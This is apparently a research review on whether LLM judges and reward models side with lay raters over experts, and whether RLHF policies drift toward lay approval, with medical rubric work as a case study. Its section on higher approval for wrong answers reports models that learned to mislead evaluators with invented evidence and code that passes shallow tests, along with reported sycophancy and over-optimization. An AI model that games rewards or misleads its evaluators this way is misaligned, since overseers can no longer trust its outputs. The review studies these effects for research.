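GPT-4 agreed more closely with lay raters than with dietitians and psychologists, but this doesn't show that it learned lay preferences from crowd data. It may have acquired those preferences in pretraining, or it may lack the knowledge to detect what experts notice. It may also have been given no criteria for judging answers, or it may respond to the same visible features of an answer as lay people do.

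### A larger comparison with newer judges

MultiPref, with 10,461 pairs of answers, allows a much larger test than the 50 questions put to GPT-4. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), two crowdworkers and two people with a graduate degree in a relevant field compared each pair. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) had three open models judge samples of 2,500 pairs, with each pair shown in both orders.

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference in points (95% interval) |
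|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 (3.4 to 10.3) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 (2.2 to 8.2) |
| Gemma-4-26B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 (0.8 to 6.7) |

All three judges lean slightly toward the crowd. The table covers only the pairs on which a judge gave the same verdict in both orders. In the analysis Jha planned as the main one, which uses all the pairs, the differences shrink to 2.2–4.3 points, and two of the three intervals reach zero. When the two groups of raters disagreed and a judge matched one of them, it matched the crowd 54–58% of the time.

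The expert verdicts are also unreliable, because the two experts on a pair disagreed half the time and a tie-breaking rule often decided what "the experts" preferred. On the 2,885 pairs where both groups were unanimous, experts and crowdworkers named opposite winners only 9.2% of the time. The comparison with the judges appears to include many pairs without this unanimity, so part of the small lean could come from the tie-breaking rule.

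### The case for crowd data

Lay raters supplied the comparisons for several early models and open datasets, and their shared tastes can carry over into a reward model. There is also good evidence that labels change how a judge chooses. For example, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a small number of new pairs to weaken reward models' preference for jargon.

*LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of how people react to advertising in chatbot answers, reports a similar result for model judges. A Qwen model with 8 billion parameters, trained on human preferences with DPO, predicted people's choices better than a majority vote of eight judges without that training, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human labels evidently gave the small model information about these raters that the larger models lacked.

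Crowd data could also explain why judges from competing developers make similar mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. Ten judges with that correlation provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21)). The correlation was higher among the most accurate commercial models. Hiring similar raters would lead developers' models to share errors, but so would training them on much of the same web text.

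Jha suggests crowd data as a possible cause of the judges' lean toward the crowd on MultiPref, but calls this an untested hypothesis because the sources of the three judges' training data are unknown. The judge that changed its verdict most often when the answers swapped places leaned most toward the crowd, and the most consistent judge leaned least. This fits the hypothesis poorly, since a learned preference should be easier to see in a consistent judge. But with only three models, differences in their training could easily produce this pattern.

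The crowd-data explanation makes a clear prediction: if the same model learned from expert labels instead, its lean should move toward the experts.

### What the base model brings

A reward model starts out as a language model, so some of its preferences may predate its training on preference data. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) studied ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 and four on Google's Gemma 2. Each model scored words from a psychological dictionary as possible answers to 54 versions of questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half the questions were about the best thing and half about the worst. The dictionary sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals (freedom, success), and communion, which concerns relationships (love, family).

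For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The differences were medium-sized, at about 0.4 standard deviations, but both families favoured communion overall. On average, Gemma's ten highest-scoring words included five communion words and no agency words, while Llama's included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

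In earlier work by the same group, two reward models from one developer, trained on the same comparisons, gave their top scores to different answers about the greatest thing ever. The one built on Gemma favored variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama favored variations of "Freedom". Different preference data can't explain this difference. Christian and colleagues then found the same split in the probabilities that the underlying language models assigned to such words, even in the pretrained versions, before any instruction tuning.

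They also used the algebra behind DPO to compare whole families. Any language model can be treated as the result of training another one on some reward, and that reward is, up to a constant, proportional to

log(π_Llama(y) / π_Gemma(y)),

where each π is the probability that a model gives to answer y. Christian and colleagues weighted this quantity so that words neither model would ever use had little influence. In all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with model size.

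The team trained new reward models from a small Llama and a small Gemma, with identical settings, to find out how much preference data would remove the gap. In the pair trained on about 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork collection, the gap narrowed early, levelled off about a third of the way through training, and never closed. The team trained other pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a separate collection. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount mattered, and it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to mitigate the gap.

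Even after 100,000 comparisons, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 still differed from the other two. Among some existing reward models, a large gap between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma remained after more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method is designed to preserve features of the base model.

By this standard, HelpSteer3, with about 40,000 comparisons, might leave many of a base model's preferences in place. But 100,000 is not a general threshold. Few comparisons in a typical collection are likely to bear on whether freedom is better than love, whereas most pairs differ in length or formatting. Bharadwaj and colleagues changed reward models quickly with small sets of targeted pairs. Christian and colleagues also used small models and trained only a limited set of added weights, which may have slowed the change.

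Inherited preferences probably last longest on topics that the preference data rarely cover. Medicine may be one of them, since few of the questions collected for *ClinAlign* were medical. However, the study of agency and communion had no expert raters, and it doesn't show that pretraining favours lay priorities over professional ones. If pretraining causes the lean toward lay priorities, a model should already side with lay people before any preference tuning, and models from different families should lean by different amounts after learning from the same labels.

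### Whose opinions do reward models match?

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) looked for preferences that reward models share. Seven open reward models scored the answer options for 493 questions from American opinion surveys. Elle converted each model's scores into percentages and measured how close they were to the answers of 60 demographic groups.

The overall match between a model and people depended mainly on the model. On a second dataset, the match ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the groups ranked in a similar order across the seven models, with an average correlation of 0.67 between the rankings. The models most closely matched people from the American South with less formal education.

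This is only weak evidence that lay raters influenced the models. The models agreed much less on the order of education groups (0.42) than on the order of income groups (0.91), and the surveys asked about opinions, not professional matters. Elle also did not retrain any of the models, so the shared order could come from preference data or from pretraining. The method may also contribute, because a reward model that barely distinguishes the options produces nearly even percentages, which will resemble those of any evenly divided group.

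*The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tests models on questions that earlier researchers had put to both lay people and legal professionals from elite law schools. Most models' answers were closer to those of the lay people. Because the models answered questions rather than compared replies, a preference for long or well-formatted replies can't explain the result. The result could still come from pretraining, preference tuning or a lack of legal knowledge.

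### Missing knowledge

A judge without specialist knowledge may overlook the same omissions as a lay rater, and both may pick the answer that looks more complete. Their verdicts will then match even if no lay rater influenced the judge. If this explains the agreement, judges should side with lay people mainly on questions that depend on specialist facts, and less often as models improve.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models could replace experts who label texts in finance, law and biomedicine. They took 200 items from each of five datasets, gave the models the experts' full guidelines, and told them to act as experts in the field. Four general models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, averaged 64–69% accuracy. Scores ranged from 43–47% on one legal dataset to 84–87% on another. Asking the models to reason step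 by step lowered all four averages, and two models built for reasoning were not significantly better in most comparisons.

The models had detailed instructions, so a lack of criteria can't be the main problem. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the models misread specialised guidelines and texts. But the study had no lay raters, so it can't show that the models made the same errors lay people would, and lay people might have done worse. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025.

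Some judges come close to experts when the task is to decide whether an answer is correct. For *QuArch* (2025), 11 specialists in computer architecture graded 925 answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet agreed with their consensus 89.4% of the time, and the specialists agreed with one another 90.9% of the time. But *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish legal qualifying exam differed substantially from those of human examiners. Having a reference answer seems to matter. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites research from the same year in which judges without one tended to give wrong answers too much credit.

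Researchers can check whether ignorance explains the judge's preference by questioning the judge separately. In the headache example, they could first ask which warning signs a good answer should mention. If the judge lists a stiff neck and blurred vision but still prefers the answer that omits them, ignorance is not the reason.

### Missing criteria

A judge asked which answer is better overall must decide how much accuracy, detail and tone should count. *JudgeProfile* (2026) suggests that people disagree mostly about this weighting. Its human raters agreed in 1,003 of 1,087 comparisons (92%) when they compared two answers on a single attribute, but in only 246 of 396 (62%) when they chose an overall winner. The study classed 21 of its 23 cases as disagreement cases, so overall agreement would probably be higher for ordinary questions.

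If missing criteria are the cause, an expert rubric should move a judge toward the experts without retraining. Two recent judges did side with experts under a clinical rubric, but asking GPT-4 about specific aspects did not consistently help. One possible reason, based on evidence cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), is that judges often apply their own reading of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and mix up separate qualities such as fluency and relevance. Standard reward models are even harder to redirect. Elle tried to steer them with prompts and found no evidence that this reduced their social biases.

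A vague prompt also can't explain why a judge leans toward lay preferences rather than away from them. It lets the judge apply its own weighting, but that weighting must have come from somewhere, and crowd data and pretraining are both possible sources. So even if a rubric removes the lean, crowd data may have caused it.

### The same surface features

Judges and lay raters could also develop the same preference independently. For example, longer answers often contain more useful information, so both might treat length as a sign of quality. If so, a judge should side with lay raters even if its training included no lay preferences, and it should stop doing so when researchers rewrite the two answers to match in length, layout and tone.

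Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three prompted judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on rewritten answers. These judges preferred the more flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for lay raters. Reward models trained on the Skywork collection were much closer to the lay raters on flattery. The prompted judges' preference for flattery therefore did not simply match lay preferences. It could have arisen independently, or their chat training could have exaggerated a weak human preference, as policy training can.

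Some influences on judges have little to do with the quality of an answer. Jha's three judges reversed their verdict on 24–45% of pairs when the answers swapped places. When one judge gave its verdict as a single digit instead of in a structured format, it agreed with its earlier verdict on only 47% of pairs. Effects of this size could create or hide a lean of four to seven points, so a small difference in agreement is poor evidence for any of the explanations.

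### An experiment that could decide

A direct test would change only the source of the labels:

1. Take one pretrained model with no preference tuning, and record which answers it prefers.
2. Have lay people and experts compare the same pairs of answers, with the same question and the same amount of time.
3. Train one copy of the model on the lay labels and another on the expert labels, with identical settings.
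4. Test both copies on new pairs that lay people and experts have also judged, and count whose side each copy takes when the two groups disagree.

If crowd data are the cause, each copy should side with the group whose preferences it was trained on. If both copies side with lay people, and the original model did too, pretraining is the more likely source. To see how much the other explanations contribute, researchers could repeat the test with relevant facts supplied, with an expert rubric, and with answers rewritten to look alike. Several explanations could be partly right. Because base models differ, researchers should also repeat the training with a second model family.

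The two sets of labels need to be equally noisy. Otherwise, the copy trained on experts might do better only because experts made fewer careless mistakes. Suppose a physician picks the better answer 82% of the time and a user 69%, which is consistent with the *ClinAlign* figures. Researchers could use the majority vote of five users, which would also be right about 82% of the time, or they could flip about a fifth of the physicians' labels at random to lower their accuracy to 69%. In a real study, they would have to estimate the noise within each group, for example by having raters repeat some comparisons.

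Existing data would support only a modest version of this experiment. In MultiPref, only about 265 of the unanimous pairs (9.2%) have opposite winners, so the two copies would learn from almost identical labels. In *ClinAlign*, a user and a given physician differ on more of the pairs (36–40%, or about 2,500 to 2,800), though many of those differences may be noise.

Even a clear result would show only that lay labels can make a judge side with lay people, not that they made GPT-4 do so. To test whether they did, a developer would have to compare versions of its own model saved before and after preference tuning.

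### The closest training studies

Several teams have trained models on MultiPref, but not to compare the effects of crdworkers' and experts' labels. *ResponseRank* picks one of the four labels for each pair at random, which mixes crowdworkers with experts. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) trains reward models either on the majority label or on all the labels together. *RE-PO* (2025) estimates each rater's reliability separately, regardless of expertise. The dataset comes from work by Miranda and colleagues on whether to send each comparison to people or an AI labeller, rather than to lay people or experts.

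A study of scientific ideas comes closer. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked scientists with recent preprints to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on their own papers. The team collected 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists, turned them into pairwise preferences, and trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on them. The table shows how often different judges matched the scientists' preferences on new pairs.

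| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Trained on social scientists' ratings, tested on social science | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Best general reward model tested | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, prompted | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The general reward model performed close to chance. The prompted judge did even worse on two of the three questions, probably because it gave many ideas nearly the same rating. Bao and colleagues gave their prompted judges the same rubric and scale as the scientists, but the correlation between the judges' and scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35. Missing criteria therefore can't explain much of the gap on this task. Training on expert labels narrowed it considerably.

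However, the gain may not have required expertise. The model was trained on thousands of comparisons of research hypotheses, and it might have learned some of the same things about the task from lay people's labels. The best general reward model was also built on a smaller Qwen3 model, so the two differed in more than their labels. Training a second copy of the 14-billion-parameter model on lay ratings of the same hypotheses would show how much of the improvement came from the scientists' expertise.

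## Do models trained on such feedback drift toward lay approval?

Lay preferences in a judge or reward model affect users only if the policy learns them. Drift toward lay approval also requires that lay ratings rise while expert ratings do not. Several experiments show that policies can learn a reward model's biases, but there is less evidence about how people then rate the answers.

### Does a policy pick up its reward model's biases?

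In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of the same policy on two versions of one reward model, the original and one with weaker biases toward features such as length and flattery. They ran the experiment with two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the policy writes a group of answers and the reward model scores them. Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, give the formula that turns each score into an "advantage":

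advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits the size of each update and includes the usual KL penalty.

Suppose four answers to the headache question score 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.0. Their average is 1.4 and their standard deviation is 0.37, so the advantages are −1.07, −0.53, 0 and 1.60. Scores of 1.00, 1.02, 1.04 and 1.10 would give the same advantages, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. If the answers in a group differ mainly in length, even a tiny bonus for length can determine which ones training encourages.

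To weaken the biases, Liu and colleagues edited only the last layer of the reward model. This layer multiplies the model's internal representation of an answer by a list of weights, w, to produce the score. For each feature, they estimated a direction C in the representation that varies with the feature, then removed some of the weight along it:

w′ = w − λ · (w·C / C·C) · C.

At λ = 1, the new weights have no component along C. The team chose λ separately for each feature, allowing accuracy on held-out preference data to fall by at most two percentage points. The version used for policy training combined edits for up to four features.

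The original reward model had a strong bias toward longer answers. Liu and colleagues collected 1,000 Chatbot Arena votes in which the user had preferred the shorter answer, even though the longer one had at least as much formatting. The original model matched 20% of these votes and the edited model matched 56%. A reward model that reflected ordinary lay preferences might also match fewer than half, because the team selected only votes for shorter answers, but 20% is very low.

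The two copies of each policy had the same starting point, questions, KL penalty and training schedule. After 80 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 assessed their answers to 100 new questions.

| Policy | Reward model | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessarily long | Sycophantic | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None (before training) | 4.24 | 53% | 6% | 274 |
| Qwen3-4B | Original | 4.29 | 74% | 8% | 331 |
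| Qwen3-4B | Edited | 4.53 | 58% | 4% | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None (before training) | 3.85 | 66% | 6% | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Original | 4.02 | 70% | 11% | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Edited | 4.01 | 55% | 3% | 291 |

Qwen's answers became 21% longer with the original reward model, and their quality barely changed. With the edited one, they became only 4% longer and their quality rose slightly more. The two reward models differed only in their last layer, so the original's biases probably caused most of the extra length.

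The effect on Llama was weaker. The share of unnecessarily long answers rose by four points with the original reward model, which could easily be chance with 100 questions. Quality improved by about the same amount with either version of the reward model, so the gain did not depend on longer answers.

The changes in sycophancy involve only a few answers per policy. Across both policies, 19 of 200 answers were sycophantic after training on the original reward model and 7 of 200 after training on the edited one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance alone. Claude also checked for unsupported confidence, which would matter in medical advice, but the table of results for the trained policies does not include it.

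Liu and colleagues also tested the reward models without training the policies. Each policy wrote a set of answers, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. As the number of Llama's answers rose from 16 to 256, the share of unnecessarily long picks rose from 70% to 74% with the original reward model and from 57% to 62% with the edited one. The edit reduced the problem at each set size but did not remove it.

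A policy picks up some biases more than others. Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO lengthened a model's answers but barely changed their formatting. Their BiasReducer experiment had no human evaluators, so it can't show whether lay readers liked the longer answers or whether experts objected to them.

### Higher approval for wrong answers

An older experiment measured human approval and correctness separately. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to answer questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five readers without a time limit had determined the correct option for each question.

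The team trained this model with two reward models. One had learned from Chatbot Arena votes, and so mainly from lay preferences, and the other from people who judged similar answers and arguments without a time limit.

In a separate experiment, Wen and colleagues trained a model to solve programming problems. They had too few human judgments to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated the students in a pilot study, who usually checked a program with two or three simple tests.

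For the final evaluation, 35 people from Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer about a passage, which they could read. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from before or after training, and they earned more money for correct verdicts.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers approved |
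|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgments without a time limit | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With 250 questions per task, chance could produce a difference in approval of up to about nine points, so the six-point rise is the least certain. The increases in approval of wrong answers are much larger.

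Approval rose 6.0 points and evaluators' errors rose 15.6 points. If correctness stayed exactly the same, evaluators approved 10.8 more wrong answers and 4.8 fewer right ones per 100 answers, so they did not simply become more generous. For the policy trained on Arena votes, the same calculation shows that they approved 8.4 more wrong answers and 1.0 more right ones.

Evaluators described how the trained models misled them. The reading model selected or invented evidence for wrong answers and made arguments with subtle reasoning errors. The coding model wrote programs that were harder to read and made fewer of the mistakes that people usually check for. Some of its incorrect programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

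In the run on Arena votes, approval rose while correctness stayed roughly flat, which looks like drift toward lay approval. The same happened with a reward based on judgments made without a time limit and with one based on automatic tests. The problem all three runs shared was that the reward could not fully check the answer. Lay taste may add to this problem, but the experiment doesn't show that it was the cause.

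Wen and colleagues describe their evaluators as experts, but for the reading task this means they had experience in reading and answering questions. The readers who set the correct answers were not specialists either, and differed from the evaluators mainly in how much time they had. An equivalent medical experiment would need physicians to decide which answers were correct.

A later study, *Machine Bullshit* (2025), also found that satisfaction and misleading language can rise together. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses received the evaluator's top rating, a reported 48% increase. On one of the study's three benchmarks, RLHF also increased all four kinds of misleading language it measured: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and true statements chosen to give a false impression. These results support the concern that satisfaction is an incomplete measure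 of quality, but the study doesn't compare lay and professional approval.

### More training can undo the gains

Even when a little training on imperfect feedback improves a policy, more training may make it worse. This is called over-optimization. The policy's reward keeps rising, but the quality it is meant to measure stops improving or falls.

Umer and colleagues tested their own variant of GRPO over five epochs, or passes through the training questions. Their variant replaces the single score per answer with a preference model that compares answers along three learned dimensions. They describe these roughly as helpfulness against verbosity, accuracy against fluency, and safety against directness. If one dimension begins to dominate, an optional controller reduces that dimension's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

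Llama-3-8B-Instruct was trained with preference models of two sizes, 2 and 8 billion parameters, both fitted to the Skywork collection. GPT-4 Turbo then compared Llama's answers to 805 questions with its own. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo preferred Llama's answer, adjusted for length.

| Preference model | Controller | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
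| 2 billion | Off | 45.4% | 48.6% | 47.1% | 43.9% | 39.3% |
| 2 billion | On | 45.6% | 48.9% | 51.1% | 50.8% | 50.2% |
| 8 billion | Off | 49.7% | 55.9% | 52.8% | 51.5% | 47.8% |
| 8 billion | On | 49.8% | 54.0% | 56.5% | 56.8% | 56.5% |

Without the controller, both policies peaked in the second epoch and then lost 8–9 points. On 805 questions, two results would usually differ by less than about five points by chance. Even after the decline, both policies did much better than the untrained Llama model, which scores roughly 23%.

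The benefit of the controller is less clear in the middle of training. The controller acts only when its measure of imbalance exceeds 0.2. In the 8-billion run without the controller, this measure was 0.11 at the end of the third epoch, but the runs with and without the controller already differed by 3.7 points. The imbalance may have briefly passed 0.2 earlier, or part of the difference may come from random variation between runs.

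Umer and colleagues report that ordinary GRPO with a single reward score also peaked early and then declined, but don't give its results for each epoch. At the third epoch it scored 41.9% with the larger reward model.

Over-optimization differs from drift toward lay approval. In these runs, GPT-4 Turbo's approval fell, and lay approval may have fallen with it. A policy's lay and expert ratings could both improve at first, then only its lay ratings, and finally neither. A test after the second epoch could therefore give a different result from one after the fifth.

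Separating the dimensions also can't add information missing from the preference data. Umer and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't recover an aspect of quality that the preference model doesn't represent. If raters never noticed that a headache answer left out the warning signs, reweighting the three dimensions wouldn't make the policy include them.

### Why another model judge can't reveal the drift

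Model judges supplied the ratings for both BiasReducer and the five-epoch runs. They can detect some changes, such as longer answers, but measuring drift toward lay approval requires comparing the opinions of lay readers and experts. A single judge's rating doesn't show what either group thinks.

The problem is clearest when the same model helps produce the feedback and then evaluates the result. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, trained a judge called RISE from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. GPT-4o wrote the judgments for the first stage of training, and the team kept only those that matched the dataset's label whichever order the two answers appeared in. For the second stage, the team used questions that GPT-4o had judged incorrectly or inconsistently, and trained RISE to prefer its own correct judgments to its incorrect ones.

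Yu and colleagues then used RISE to label answers for training another model, the policy. For each question, the policy wrote 16 answers and RISE compared them in a knockout tournament. The two best and two worst answers became training pairs for DPO. The team also trained the policy on GPT-4o's labels, and GPT-4o scored all the results on AlignBench, a Chinese-language benchmark.

| Policy | Overall | Language | Reasoning |
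|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.20 | 7.61 | 7.41 |
| Trained on GPT-4o's labels | 7.40 | 7.95 | 7.68 |
| Trained on RISE's labels | 7.60 | 7.97 | 7.79 |

GPT-4o therefore wrote the judgments that started RISE's training, labelled data for the rival policy and scored both policies. If GPT-4o overrates detailed answers, RISE may have learned to do the same, and both policies may have learned to write more detailed answers. GPT-4o would then rate the added detail as an improvement.

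GPT-4o gave the higher scores to the policy trained with RISE, so it did not simply favour its own labels. But that policy's advantage may be smaller than the overall scores suggest, since it leads by only 0.02 points on language and 0.11 on reasoning. The overall score can't be an average of these two scores, because it is lower than both in every row.

A shared bias can hide a loss of quality. Suppose training makes answers one unit fuller and lowers their expert-judged quality by 0.3. If the evaluating judge adds 0.5 for each unit of fullness, the measured change is −0.3 + 0.5 = +0.2, so the policy appears to have improved even though experts would rate it worse.

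Liu and colleagues avoided direct circularity by using a judge from another developer, Claude, and told it not to reward length, formatting, confidence or flattery. This makes their test more informative, but judges from different developers can still share biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

Researchers could check a judge against experts before relying on it, but they would need to use answers from the trained policy, because training can make answers harder to judge. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators' error rate rose from 41% to 48% after the policy was trained on the reward model fitted to Arena votes. A judge that agrees well with physicians about ordinary answers may also do worse on answers from a policy that has learned to get high scores.

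### What a direct test would need

A direct test of drift would train two policies in a specialist field, one on feedback derived from lay people and one on feedback derived from experts. It would have four requirements:

1. **The same starting policy.** Both policies should begin as copies of one model. The researchers should also test the original, because drift is a change from that starting point.
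2. **Lay and expert feedback on the same answers.** As in the experiment proposed for judges, both groups should answer the same question about the same pairs, and the two sets of labels should match in number and noise.
3. **Comparable amounts of optimization.** The researchers should use the same algorithm and compare the policies at several points in training.
4. **Blind evaluation by lay people and experts.** Evaluators should not know which policy wrote an answer. Experts should rate accuracy and safety separately from overall preference.

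Using the same KL penalty isn't enough to meet the third requirement, an equal amount of optimization, because doubling every reward has the same effect on the ideal policy as halving the penalty's coefficient. GRPO removes differences in reward scale by dividing by the standard deviation, but one policy could still move further from the starting policy than the other. Researchers could measure each policy's KL distance from the starting policy and compare the policies at equal distances.

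The algorithm also affects the result. When Umer and colleagues normalised all three dimensions together instead of separately, with the same preference model and questions, the policy's answers became about 30% longer and its win rate fell by about four points. The amount of training can also reverse a comparison. With the larger preference model, the run without the controller was two points ahead after two epochs but almost nine points behind after five.

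The following invented results would be good evidence that lay feedback causes drift. Each figure is the share of comparisons in which evaluators prefer the trained policy's answer to the original's, so 50% means no change.

| Feedback used for training | Lay evaluators | Expert evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| From lay people | 65% | 48% |
| From experts | 58% | 60% |

The first row fits the definition of drift, and the second shows that the result depends on who supplied the feedback. With lay feedback, the policy gains 17 points more among lay evaluators than among experts, but with expert feedback it gains two points less. If both rows showed 65% and 48%, lay labels would not explain the drift, which might instead come from asking only for an overall preference or from too much optimization.

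Showing that expert ratings stayed flat takes a lot of data. With one expert verdict on each of 100 questions, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about ten points, which could hide a large loss. Reducing the margin to five points takes about 385 questions. Careless experts would also push the result toward 50%, so researchers should have several experts judge some of the same answers and check how well they agree.

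The experiments that give the most detail about their policies meet only some of the four requirements:

| Study | Same starting policy | Lay and expert feedback compared | Comparable optimization | Human evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | Yes | No | Not reported | Blind and timed, with known correct answers |
| Liu and colleagues (BiasReducer) | Yes | No, original and edited reward models | Same schedule and penalty | No |
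| Umer and colleagues | Yes | No | Several points in training | No |
| Yu and colleagues (RISE) | Yes | No, two model judges | Not reported | No |

None of these four studies meets every requirement, and none tests advice in a professional field such as medicine, law or counselling. BiasReducer has the best-controlled training, and it shows that a reward model's bias can change a policy. The experiment by Wen and colleagues has the best evaluation, and it shows that training can raise human approval without improving correctness. Together they make drift plausible, but they used different models, rewards and tasks, so they aren't a direct test of it.

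### What this suggests for specialist fields

Training on lay feedback could also improve expert ratings. Physicians and users in *ClinAlign* agreed 60–64% of the time, more than the 50% expected by chance, so a policy that moved slightly toward users' choices should improve by physicians' standards, at least at first.

Further training could change this. Once the policy rarely makes mistakes that both groups notice, it can still gain reward through features that only lay people like. It may also produce answers unlike any in the original comparisons, and the 60–64% agreement may not hold for them. If this inference from the pairwise data and the over-optimization results is right, expert ratings would rise early in training and then level off or fall.

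The risk is probably greatest where readers can't check an answer. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators had the relevant passage and still approved 70% of the wrong answers from the policy trained on Arena votes. A patient reading about a headache usually has no such passage. However, developers may add expert-written rubrics or factual checks to the reward, which would reward the policy for keeping details that lay readers overlook.

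In counselling, training on lay approval may do little to make a policy behave like a professional. The lay raters in *What Users Cannot See* found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, although the model judges detected differences between them. A policy trained only on such ratings could move toward the friend's style without losing lay approval, even if a counsellor thought the user needed to hear another interpretation of events.

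## What changes when experts write the rubrics or the labels?

A developer who wants a medical reward to reflect professional standards can ask physicians to choose the better answers or to write the criteria that a model judge applies. Lyu and colleagues did both for *ClinAlign*. The result is still AI feedback because a model scores the answers, but physicians have more say over the scoring criteria.

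### From physicians' choices to reusable principles

Starting from the physicians' majority choice on each of the 7,034 medical pairs, the team produced a rubric for each pair in four steps:

1. GPT-5.1 received the question, both answers and the physicians' choice, and drafted 7 to 20 items that a grader could check.
2. One physician flagged wrong items, clarified vague ones and pointed out missing checks.
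3. A second physician audited the changes. If the two disagreed, the rubric went back for another round.
4. GPT-5.1 put the approved rubric into a standard format.

About 75% of the rubrics passed in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds. The physicians' 632 hours of work cost $15,173 and averaged 5.4 minutes per question. If that time covers all the work (three preference labels and an average of 1.34 rounds of review and audit), each task took just under a minute, which is about how long clinicians on MedArena took just to choose between two answers. The physicians therefore probably approved much of GPT-5.1's wording and wrote little of their own.

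To cover more questions without reviewing each rubric, the team looked for patterns in the approved items. They sorted the rubrics by the urgency of the question, the kind of uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task (21 in all). Software grouped similar items, GPT-5.1 condensed each group into a sentence, and physicians edited the results into 119 principles. For a new question, GPT-5.1 identifies the situation, looks up the matching principles and turns them into rubric items.

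The headache question would probably count as "conditionally emergent", because key details are missing and a dangerous cause is possible. That category's definition calls for clarifying questions and clear warning signs, which answer B provides and answer A does not. The team used the principles to generate rubrics for 16,872 more questions.

### How much did the physicians add?

Lyu and colleagues trained Qwen3 policies with GRPO, and a separate model, Qwen3-32B, scored the answers against the rubrics. The main test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. The table shows results for a policy with 4 billion parameters. The last two columns come from another medical benchmark, LLMEval-Med.

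| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench-Hard | HealthBench overall | Reasoning | Safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5.2% | 40.6% | 39.2% | 66.1% |
| GPT-5.1's drafts | 21.2% | 46.9% | 39.2% | 85.3% |
| Drafts revised by physicians | 22.9% | 51.0% | 46.1% | 81.7% |
| Generated from principles, same questions | 24.4% | 51.1% | 42.2% | 80.7% |
| Generated from principles, with 16,872 more questions | 27.2% | 52.9% | 44.7% | 87.2% |

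With the larger set of questions, a 30-billion-parameter policy rose from 15.0% to 33.4% on HealthBench-Hard, slightly above OpenAI's o3 at 31.6%.

Rubrics revised by physicians raised the small policy's score on HealthBench-Hard by 17.7 points, but GPT-5.1's unrevised drafts alone raised it by 16.0. The revisions added more to the overall HealthBench score (4.1 points) and to reasoning (6.9 points), while the safety score fell by 3.6 points. These are single results without margins of error, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

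The drafts also contained some expert judgment, because GPT-5.1 had seen which answer the physicians preferred. The comparison therefore isolates the value of the revisions, not of the physicians' whole contribution. The team already has both sets of labels, so it could run a more revealing variant that bases the drafts on the users' original choices and keeps everything else the same. If the resulting policy did as well as the one trained on physicians' choices, lay labels would be doing little harm through the drafts.

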